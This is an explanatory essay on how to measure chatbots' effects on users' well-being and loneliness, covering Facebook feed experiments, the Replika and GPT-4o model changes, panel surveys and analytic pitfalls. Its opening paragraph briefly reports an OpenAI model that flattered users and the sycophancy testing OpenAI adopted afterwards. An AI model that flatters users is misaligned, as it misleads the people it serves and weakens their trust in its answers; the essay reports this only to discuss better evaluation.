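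OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even minor updates. These changes make another obviously flattering model less likely. They don't include measuring how users feel or what they believe after several months with a new model, so a slower or subtler effect could still go unnoticed.

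### What Facebook's experiments measured

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. Some people saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. The software hid each of these posts with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. For two control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

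People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own updates, by 0.1 percentage points (0.02 SD). People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points (also 0.02 SD). The effects on words of the opposite emotion were smaller. (The paper gives one of them as 0.001 SD, which looks like a misprint because the reported test statistic implies about 0.01.) With about 155,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect effects of roughly 0.01 SD.

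The study reached that precision because Facebook counted words automatically instead of surveying users. But word counts are an imperfect measure of mood, because people may match the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different. The same doubt would apply if a chatbot company judged its users' moods from their messages, because users are replying to the model whose effect the company wants to measure.

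Facebook didn't ask these people for specific consent, relying on the data policy they had accepted when they joined. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, did ask for consent when it worked with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US election. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months, these sources supplied 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed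 significantly, and seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero.

Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. That figure comes from the least precise measure, which combined vote choice with opinions of the candidates. For dislike of the other party, the minimum detectable effect was 0.019 SD. Without baseline survey answers, a trial of this size would have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.037 SD, so those answers probably explained around three quarters of the variance in that measure.

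Other experiments in the project changed other parts of the feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some people posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but polarization and political knowledge didn't change significantly. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removing reshared posts for three months lowered participants' news knowledge but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on any of the political outcomes measured in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

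Social media may have affected politics more than these results suggest. Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, points out in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the feed experiments reduced one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 percent for a month and a half, while that person's friends and family carried on as before. He roughly estimates that the effect on the whole country over many years could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure. The multiplier is mostly guesswork, and Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarization, which began 20 years before social media existed. But his point also applies to chatbots, because finding an effect of 0.01 SD in a six-month holdout wouldn't show that ten years of chatbot use has the same effect.

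Results also depend on what an experiment changes. Science Media Centre Spain describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which researchers used a browser extension to vary how much hostile and anti-democratic political content 1,256 volunteers saw over ten days. Polarization rose when volunteers saw more of this content and fell when they saw less. The Facebook experiment had reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical ones, so the two results could both be right.

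### Adding a survey to a model release

A chatbot company could copy much of the design that Nyhan and colleagues used:

1. Invite a random sample of users, inside the app, to join a study in which their chatbot may change. Ask for consent before assigning anyone to a model.
2. Survey the people who agree, preferably twice, on well-being, loneliness and the beliefs that an audit of the two models has picked out. Nyhan and colleagues ran two surveys before their experiment began.
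3. Sort participants into blocks of similar people and randomly assign half of each block to the new model, without telling them which model they have.
4. Send both groups the same surveys on the same days, by email as well as in the app, so that people who have stopped using the chatbot can still answer.
5. Compare the groups as assigned, adjusting for the baseline answers and following a plan registered in advance.

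The company should also decide beforehand when to stop. Nyhan and colleagues had a rule to end their experiment early if certain measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

With as many participants as the Facebook study and a correlation of 0.7 between baseline and later scores, this design would have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.026 SD, which is just small enough to detect a fall of 0.03 SD. The Facebook study started with 28,296 eligible participants. If only 1.3 percent of people accept the invitation, as in the 2020 project, the company would have to invite about 2.2 million to start with that many. OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it would need to invite fewer than 1 in 500 of them.

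### What can go wrong

A response rate of 1.3 percent limits who the result applies to, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the two models if people join before they are assigned to one. In the 2020 experiments, people who kept the ordinary Facebook feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average American user, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Heavy users would probably be overrepresented in a chatbot study too. Researchers can give them less weight, but they can't correct for characteristics they haven't measured, such as an unusual willingness to talk about feelings.

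Unequal response rates are worse, for the same reason as differential attrition. Suppose a company skips the recruitment step and surveys people a month after the release. Ten percent of those with the old model answer, but only 9 percent of those with the new one do, because some unhappy users have left. If the missing people would have scored 0.3 SD lower than those who answered, the new model appears to raise well-being by 0.03 SD when it has no effect. Comparing response rates would reveal the problem, and emailing the survey to people who had left would reduce it.

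Companies usually assign models by account, but a study measures effects on people, who may have one account for work and another at home. Suppose 30 percent of participants have a second account, do half their chatting there, and have it assigned separately. The average difference in exposure between the groups falls to 85 percent of what it would be with one account per person, and the study needs nearly 40 percent more people to detect the same effect. If the company can link the accounts, it should assign both to the same model.

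Rival chatbots are harder to handle, because the company can't see what happens on them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer 2023) reports that people given the chronological feed in that experiment moved some of their time to other apps, spending 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube. If lonely users leave a colder version of ChatGPT for a warmer competitor, the study also measures the effect of that move. A company deciding whether to release the model should arguably include that effect, since users will move after the real release too, but a researcher who wants to know what coldness does to people who stay needs to separate it out. Participants should therefore report which other chatbots they use and for how long.

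A change can also upset people simply because it is a change. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those told their companion now understood language better scored an average of 21 out of 100 on questions about mourning the old one, compared with 14 among those told nothing had changed. If real updates have a similar effect, a new model could look harmful for its first few weeks. Novelty could also make it look better than it is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warm chatbots wore off over 20 sessions.

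To separate the effect of switching from the effect of the new model, a company can look at new users, who have no old model to miss. If the new model lowers well-being among existing users but not new ones, the switch is a likely cause, though new users may differ in other ways. The company can also plot the difference between the groups week by week to see whether it fades.

Most tests are too short to detect slow changes, which is the main reason to keep a holdout. Suppose a company releases ten updates in two years and each lowers well-being by 0.005 SD. Without baseline data, detecting any one of these effects would take about 630,000 people per group. If a single holdout stays on the original model for the full two years, the difference grows to 0.05 SD, and about 6,300 people per group are enough. The company couldn't tell which update was responsible, but it would know that the updates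 together had lowered well-being. Few companies will want to run an outdated model for two years, and the people kept on it may leave or demand the new one. Smaller holdouts, each lasting through several updates, would be a reasonable compromise.

A problem with long experiments is that the product may change while they are running. During the 2020 feed experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit misinformation about the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during roughly the same period. Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Part of that gap may therefore have come from the emergency changes,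 although the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

The random assignment was still valid, but the experiment compared the chronological feed with a temporary version of the algorithm. Chatbots can change just as quickly, as when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions overnight. A published rollout should include a log of every change to either model, its instructions or its safety filters.

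### When a chatbot arrives or disappears in one place first

Without a company's cooperation, researchers have to look for events that changed some people's access but not others'. The best-known example is Facebook's opening to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a regular health survey at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 SD.

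The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose average well-being falls from 60 to 57 at colleges where Facebook has arrived and from 61 to 60 at colleges that don't have it yet. The 1-point fall is an estimate of the change that would have happened without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is −3 − (−1), or −2 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must follow parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook their averages would have changed by the same amount.

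Researchers can check whether well-being followed parallel trends across colleges before Facebook arrived, though they can't observe what would have happened without it. If well-being was already falling faster at the colleges that got Facebook first, researchers using this method would attribute to Facebook a decline that had begun earlier. They should also compare each newly added college only with colleges that don't have Facebook yet. If the harm grows over time, well-being is still getting worse at colleges that already have Facebook, so using them as the comparison would hide part of the effect.

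Most people with internet access could sign up for general chatbots within months of the launch, so these didn't spread college by college. But universities and school districts buy licenses at different times, and features often reach some countries or subscribers before others. Institutions that buy early may differ from those that wait, for instance because their students are already heavy users, so it is essential to compare the two groups' trends from before the early buyers got access. A district with more schools than licenses could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which schools go first.

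Comparing people before and after they choose to take up a chatbot is much less convincing. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users that compared their Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. Their posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. The university calls this one of the first causal studies of its kind. A causal reading assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika, but people may well turn to a companion app when their lives are getting worse. A rise in signs of loneliness in the few months before the first mention would be strong evidence against that assumption.

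**National blocks** affect everyone in a country at once, so individuals don't choose whether to stop using a chatbot. Italy's data-protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there from the end of March 2023 until April 28. In principle, researchers could compare the change in Italians' mood over those weeks with the change in Spain or France. They would have to assume that nothing else affected mood in Italy alone and that Italians didn't use a VPN to get around the block or switch to another chatbot.

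If 5 percent of Italians used ChatGPT and losing it changed their mood by 0.1 SD, the national average would move by 0.005 SD, far too little for ordinary surveys to detect. Surveying only users would make the effect easier to detect, but someone would have had to identify them before the block. Even a very large survey would cover only one blocked country. Researchers can check the result by repeating the analysis as if the block had happened in each of 20 other countries. If several of them show changes as large as Italy's, ordinary national ups and downs could explain the result.

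On February 3, 2023, Italy had also ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. That case makes an even worse experiment, because the company responded by removing erotic roleplay from the app worldwide. Users in Spain and France therefore lost part of the app too, and comparing them with Italian users would measure only the difference between losing the whole app and losing part of it.

**Outages** are short, so they suit studies of momentary mood better than studies of loneliness. They also come without warning, so researchers would need a survey already running when the chatbot fails. Suppose 20,000 people each answer one question about their mood every week, at a random waking hour. About 900 would answer during a five-hour outage. If all of them used the chatbot and there were plenty of answers from other weeks for comparison, researchers could detect a change of about 0.09 SD.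 If only 40 percent used it, the smallest detectable effect among users would be about 0.15 SD.

Outages don't happen completely at random. Systems may fail when demand is unusually high, such as during exam week, when students are already tense. Comparing users with non-users during the same hours helps only if exams affect both groups equally. Researchers can also check whether the two groups' moods moved together at the same hour in earlier weeks, and whether use of rival chatbots jumped during the outage. Even a clean result would be hard to interpret, because a student's annoyance at being unable to finish an essay doesn't show how ChatGPT affects her mood in an ordinary week.

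### When a familiar chatbot changes

When Replika removed erotic roleplay, companions that had flirted with users began to change the subject. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from about 93 to 374 a day, and negative posts came to far outnumber positive ones. Posts containing phrases linked to mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent of posts) to 63 (0.65 percent).

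De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of negative posts didn't rise at the same time of year in 2022, so the season doesn't explain the increase. It didn't rise after another Replika update in June 2023 either, so people weren't just reacting to any update. They also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and found that 60 of them linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika.

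It is harder to say how many users felt worse, because people with complaints post more, so posts can become more negative even if no one's mood changes. Boles (2026), in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a larger study by De Freitas of 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, and reports that the negative share of Replika posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the 30 days after the update. If people with complaints had posted four times as often while everyone else posted as before, the share would have risen from 13 to 37 percent without any change in how anyone felt. Following the same users before and after the update would be a better test, though it would still miss people who rarely post.

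The Replika update also coincided with other news. De Freitas and colleagues split the posts at February 3, the day of the Italian order, so some users may have been worried about losing the app altogether. They present their findings as evidence that company actions can harm users, but acknowledge that this part of the research is correlational. To test the cause directly, they randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates, although people may predict their own grief badly. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 among those who imagined a companion that had turned cold, compared with 8 among those who imagined no change. When the company in the scenario let users go back to the original, mourning after the cold update averaged 39.

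Replika's real reversal could have made a better experiment. In March 2023, the company let users restore their old companions if they had signed up before February 1. People who joined in the last days of January could not have known about that cutoff, so they should have been much like people who joined in the first days of February. Comparing the two groups' well-being that spring would have shown how having the option to go back affected users, at least those who had only recently met their companions. Researchers could have tested whether the groups were comparable by checking for a sudden change in sign-ups or users' ages on February 1.

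OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o affected many more people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 6–7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users, thousands of whom were protesting within hours. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic".

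In De Freitas's study, the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20 to 33 percent after the switch to GPT-5, a smaller increase than for Replika. Boles notes that OpenAI had advertised the release in advance. Many posts may therefore have been about whether GPT-5 lived up to its publicity. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27 percent of the 1,482 posts Lai analysed from the campaign to save GPT-4o showed emotional attachment to the model. Those posts came from people who cared enough to campaign, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached.

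Protest posts are also meant to persuade. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts by theme, and 6,262, about 11 percent, concerned collective action. A user who hopes to get OpenAI to reverse its decision has a reason to describe his grief as strongly as he can. He may be sincere, but researchers would learn more from a survey he had been answering since before the campaign began.

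With such a survey, the changes in access to GPT-4o would have made a fairly good natural experiment. Paying users got the model back in August 2025, while most others didn't. If having it improved well-being, paying users should have started to report higher well-being than the others that month, and the gap should have closed in February 2026, when paying users lost the model too. Few other causes would produce both changes at the right times. Researchers would have to define the paying group as everyone who was already paying before August, whether or not they used GPT-4o, because some people may have subscribed just to get it back.

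Even this would measure the effect of losing a familiar model rather than the effect of using it. A person might grieve the loss of a chatbot whether it had helped her through a bad year or replaced her friends.

A company retiring a popular model could learn more by randomizing when users lose it. Half of the consenting users, chosen at random, would lose it in the first week and the other half in the ninth. Surveys in weeks 2, 4 and 8 would show how much people miss it and how quickly they recover. With about 390 people per group, the study could detect an effect of 0.2 SD among devoted users. No one would lose the model earlier than the company had originally planned.

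## Panel surveys that follow users over time

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether a person's loneliness rose before or after their chatbot use did. The panels so far give fairly consistent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker, and it depends on how researchers measure loneliness.

### What a single survey can show

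The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* links asking AI tools health questions to anxiety and depression in a survey of nearly 100,000 young American adults. About 52 percent of those who asked such questions screened positive for anxiety, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. For depression, the figures were 47 and 38 percent. The university also describes the anxiety gap as 52 percent greater odds, which is easy to misread because the share who screened positive was only about a fifth higher.

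If the underlying scores follow a normal curve, each gap equals about 0.23 SD, more than twice the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they paid people to give up AI. With so many respondents, chance can't explain the gaps. But they could reflect reverse causation, in which the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. For example, a student who has panic attacks has more reason than most to ask a chatbot why his heart is racing.

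Yusen Zhai, who led the study, also describes how a chatbot could do harm. A worried person asks for reassurance, the answer raises a new doubt, and she asks again. Both processes could be at work, and a single survey would find the same gap whichever was stronger. The researchers adjusted for age, race, sex and socioeconomic status, but this doesn't help much, because none of these shows who was already anxious. The survey responses also date from 2023 and 2024, when people who asked chatbots about their health were early adopters.

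A Harvard-led study mentioned in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) has the same problem. The Harvard-led study found that daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to have moderate depression, but someone who is depressed may use a chatbot every day because she has trouble sleeping.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

A second survey lets researchers compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. This matters in the invented example below, where three people report their weekly hours with a chatbot and their loneliness on a scale from 0 to 12.

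| Person | Hours in January | Loneliness in January | Hours in June | Loneliness in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Ana averages 2 hours of use and a loneliness score of 2.5, Ben 5 hours and 5.5, and Chloe 8 hours and 8.5, so each extra hour goes with one more point of loneliness. A researcher who had only the January answers would find nearly the same slope, 0.8 points per hour. Yet each person was less lonely when they used the chatbot more than when they used it less, by half a point per hour. Chloe, for example, may have an illness that keeps her at home and makes her both lonely and a heavy user, while the chatbot relieves her loneliness a little.

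Researchers estimate the slope within people using a fixed-effects analysis. They subtract each person's average from each of their answers, then relate the remaining variation in chatbot use to the remaining variation in the outcome. This removes the influence of everything about a person that stays the same, including temperament and childhood, even if no one measured it. Researchers usually also subtract the average change between surveys, which removes seasonal effects that are the same for everyone. In the example, season can't explain the pattern because Ben's use fell while the others' rose.

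Fixed effects don't remove the influence of things that change, such as a breakup between January and June. If a person's loneliness and chatbot use both rose over those months, fixed effects also don't establish which rose first, and either could have caused the other.

Researchers who have at least three surveys can look at the order of events with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's usual level of loneliness and of chatbot use, then relates departures from those levels over time:

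loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

chatbot use now = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

Each quantity is the difference from the person's own usual level. The coefficients a and c measure how long a departure from that level lasts. The coefficient b should be positive if chatbots make people lonelier, and d should be positive if loneliness drives people to chatbots. An older version of the model leaves out the usual levels, so stable differences between people distort the estimates of b and d. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that this can give those estimates the wrong sign.

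Even the better model assumes that nothing unmeasured changes first and then affects both. Its results also depend on the gap between surveys. If a bad week leads to long conversations and the effect on loneliness fades within a month, surveys four months apart will miss most of that effect.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed a panel of 2,149 adults with four surveys over 12 months. Half of them were in Britain and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. At each survey, 26 to 30 percent had recently used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on a life decision (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

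Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social chatbot use four months later. People whose chatbot use had increased also tended to report more isolation at the next survey. Both findings used a single question to measure isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted how connected people felt later.

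The path from loneliness to chatbot use has better support, since it appeared with both measures. The two results for the opposite path may not conflict. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, attributes the difference to how stable the measures are. A broad measure that hardly moves in four months leaves little change for chatbot use to predict. The result for the single question may also have been a false positive. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

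A panel like this one can detect fairly small effects. The 979 people who answered all four surveys provide about 2,900 four-month intervals. If the intervals were independent, researchers could detect a coefficient of about 0.05. This means that when a person's chatbot use rises by one standard deviation of its usual fluctuation, her loneliness later rises by 0.05 standard deviations of its own usual fluctuation. If such fluctuations make up 30 percent of the total variance in loneliness, that increase is just under 0.03 of the overall standard deviation. The smallest detectable effect is actually larger, because four answers give only a rough estimate of a person's usual level.

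But an effect on individuals may not change the population's average. Average social use of chatbots didn't change significantly during the year. If each person's loneliness rose and fell in proportion to their use, the panel's average loneliness would not have changed. To predict the change in a population's loneliness, researchers have to multiply the effect per unit of use by the change in average use, so the predicted change will be much larger in a year when use is growing quickly.

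*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 adults in Japan for six months and distinguished seven kinds of use, including conversation, advice, translation and programming. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. The link disappeared when the researchers analysed change over the six months. They suggest that the effect may be short-lived, but reverse causation or stable differences between people would produce the same pattern and seem at least as likely.

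Programming with ChatGPT was linked to a decline in well-being over time, and loneliness didn't explain the link. The effect could be real, since programmers may have watched a chatbot take over work they enjoyed. But the study tested seven kinds of use, so one significant result could easily be a false positive. Another panel should test the programming result before anyone relies on it.

A harmful effect should be easiest to find among users of companion apps. *Living with AI Companions* followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for an average of 12 months. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). The researchers found an indirect link of −0.03, because heavy users tended to remain so, and those using it heavily at the second survey had lower well-being then.

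That last step compares use and well-being at the same survey, so the order of events is unknown. People who had a bad year may have kept using the app because of it, and people who made new friends may have stopped. The researchers measured time spent with other people only at the second survey, so they would have needed a third to check whether it fell after chatbot use rose.

### Feeling less capable after six months

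Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It also matched their answers with records of how they used Claude, which few outside researchers can do. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Among those who answered twice, the average capability rating fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points. The other three ratings didn't change significantly.

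If capability scores have an SD of about 0.6 points, they fell by 0.15 SD overall, five times the 0.03 SD shift that would matter across a billion users. For the other measures, the panel was too small to rule out a 0.03 SD shift. With 624 people and a correlation of 0.7 between the two surveys, the smallest average change it could detect was about 0.09 SD.

Claude probably didn't cause the fall. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in people's use explained it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that people whose use rose felt slightly more capable, if anything. This comparison is more informative than the overall trend because it tracks changes within individuals. But it would miss an effect that doesn't depend on how much time people spend using Claude. For example, a young programmer might feel less capable because she has seen what AI can do, however much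 she uses it herself.

Anthropic points out that many young people start school or a new job in September, and beginners often feel less able than they did in their old surroundings. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. If 20-year-old non-users had also dropped by 0.27 points, Claude would be an unlikely cause.

What the results mean also depends on the wording of the questions. The largest fall, 0.12 points, was in how strongly people agreed that they were building new knowledge and skills. Someone can agree less strongly and still be as skilled as before, and Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly.

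In Anthropic's interviews with 535 participants about their abilities, 15 percent described a skill that had got worse. The share was 25 percent among those aged 18 to 24 and 7 percent among those 45 or older. Yet people who described a decline didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower. Anthropic suspects that people have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, their ratings could stay level while their ability to work without AI declines. Detecting this would require testing their skills without AI, which the study didn't do.

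Anthropic emphasizes the link between well-being and what it calls intentionality, or using AI deliberately rather than out of habit. Intentionality had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no correlation with any of the four. However, people rated their own intentionality in the same survey as their well-being, and some people rate themselves highly on everything. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the correlations with capability and life satisfaction weakened. Those with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear, though the one with self-knowledge may arise because people who know themselves well find it easier to decide when to use AI.

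Outside researchers criticized the measures and the sample. Anthropic wrote its own questions, so no one can compare a capability score of 4.12 with the scores of people outside the study. Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Faisal also quotes Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, who noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but said that the findings matched his own observations.

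### What else changes between surveys

The time of year also affects people who aren't new students. People may be lonelier in January than in June, so a panel that runs from winter to summer can make any product look beneficial. Surveying people in the same month each year avoids this, as does using a comparison group, provided the season affects both groups alike.

The effects of news coverage are harder to remove. After a month of stories about people who became dependent on chatbots, users may rate themselves as more dependent even if their behavior hasn't changed. Stories about AI replacing workers could make a person feel less capable whether or not she uses a chatbot. Subtracting the average change between surveys removes an effect that everyone shares, but heavy users may read more about AI than light users do, so the news may affect them more. Researchers could ask participants how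 much AI news they have seen, and also ask about things the news should not affect, such as how often they ate with friends.

Answering a survey can also change people. The Claude users agreed less in September than in March that they controlled how much they used AI and that using it was a considered choice. They may have lost some control, or the March questions may have made them notice habits they had overlooked. Asking a fresh sample of similar users the same questions in September would help distinguish these explanations.

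Life events are the most obvious cause of both loneliness and chatbot use, and Folk and Dunn asked about several, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less socially connected after a breakup, but they didn't tend to use chatbots more after any of these events. This counts against the idea that breakups explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. A list of events will still miss gradual changes, such as friends growing distant or a job getting worse.

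People also drop out of panels. Only 37 percent of the Character.AI users answered the second survey, and nearly all of those who didn't had stopped using Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. The odds of returning were 37 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of chatbot use at the start, and 27 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being. Comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second would therefore show a fall in average well-being even if nobody's had changed.

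To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which first predicts who will return, then adjusts the main results for unmeasured differences between people who return and people who don't. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to well-being. The number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific was one of the predictors, and it was strongly related to returning. But it may also be connected to well-being in other ways, since people who do a lot of paid surveys may be short of money or spend more time at home.

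Anthropic's survey had a 28 percent response rate, and the 624 people who returned may have changed in ways that the other 1,568 didn't. Dropout can't have caused the fall in the average capability score by changing who was counted, because both scores come from the same 624 people.

The group of people who don't use chatbots is also shrinking. Imagine 50 non-users with an average well-being of 62. Over the next year, 30 of them, who average 64, start using a chatbot, and the remaining 20 average 59. Researchers who surveyed only non-users each year would see average well-being fall by 3 points, even though no one's well-being had changed. A panel avoids this mistake by following all 50. But with fixed effects, researchers can estimate the effect of starting to use a chatbot only from people who start or stop between surveys, and there will be fewer of them each year. If only 100 panel members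 start in a given year, the smallest average effect researchers could detect would be about 0.22 SD, again assuming a correlation of 0.7.

### Errors in reported use

Most panels rely on participants to estimate their own use, and people do this badly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, found a correlation of only about 0.38 between self-reports and logs. If reports of chatbot use are as inaccurate, and the errors are unrelated to mood, a true correlation of −0.10 between use and well-being would appear as −0.04. Detecting it would take about seven times as many people as with accurate records.

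Errors in reported use bias estimates more when researchers study change. Suppose true use has a variance of 1 across people and a correlation of 0.8 between surveys, and each report adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Two thirds of the variance in a single report is then real. In the difference between two reports, the real part has a variance of 0.4 and the errors have a variance of 1, so only 29 percent is real. An estimated effect per hour of use would shrink to 29 percent of its true size. Fixed effects remove the bias from stable differences between people, but they greatly increase the bias from errors in reported use.

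This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated from one survey to the next. Someone who always reports double her actual hours distorts the results less, because her reported changes still go in the right direction. The worst errors depend on mood. A lonely person may be ashamed of his evenings with a chatbot and understate them, which would hide harm, or he may dwell on them and overstate them, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

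Anthropic's records avoid these errors but cover only Claude. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude appears to have increased her chatbot use, although her total may be the same. Researchers also can tell little from minutes of use about whether someone was asking for company or for a spreadsheet formula, so they have to work that out from the conversations.

### When the choice of analysis decides the result

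Folk and Dunn got a different answer about chatbots and later loneliness when they changed the measure. Researchers using panel data face many such choices. With four measures of well-being, three of chatbot use, two gaps between surveys, two ways of handling dropout and four optional control variables, they could run 768 different analyses. If they try a few dozen and report only the one that gives a clear result, readers cannot judge how much the result depended on the choice. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice may seem reasonable at the time.

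In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) proposed running every defensible analysis and reporting all the results. Researchers plot the estimates from lowest to highest as a curve, with marks below showing which choices produced each one. To test whether the whole curve could be due to chance, they can shuffle the records of chatbot use between participants, rerun all 768 analyses, and repeat this several hundred times. In a panel, they must keep each person's history together when shuffling, to preserve the links between that person's answers. If the real median estimate is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

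The best-known use of the method was in the debate over whether screens harm teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, applied it to three surveys with a total of more than 350,000 young people in Britain and the United States. Technology use was negatively linked to well-being but explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in it. The link between regularly eating potatoes and well-being was nearly as negative.

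Their critics then used the same method and reached a different conclusion. In *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) separated social media from other screen use and girls from boys. They found considerably stronger links to poor mental health for girls who used social media a lot. The method showed which analytic choices changed the result, but not which choices were right. An average over all kinds of screen use doesn't measure the same thing as an estimate for teenage girls on Instagram.

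Chatbot researchers will face the same disagreement. A curve that combines homework help with companionship could hide an effect of companionship. Some control variables, such as time with friends, don't belong in the analyses because chatbots may affect loneliness through them. If every analysis shares a flaw, such as reverse causation, agreement among 768 of them doesn't make the result more convincing.

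### What national panels could add

Several countries already have large panels that were tracking well-being long before ChatGPT. Britain's Understanding Society and Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, for example, return to the same households every year with questions about health, work and satisfaction with life. A short set of questions on AI would make them much more useful for this purpose:

- On how many of the past seven days did you use an AI chatbot, and for about how long on a typical day?
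- Did you use it for work or study, for information, for personal advice, or for company?
- Which chatbots did you use?
- When did you first start using one at least once a week?
- May researchers link your answers to your usage records?

Asking people when they started using chatbots would let researchers use well-being scores from before anyone had one. People will misremember the date, but for a yearly survey it only has to be roughly right. Researchers could then check whether future users' well-being was falling before they started, which would point to reverse causation.

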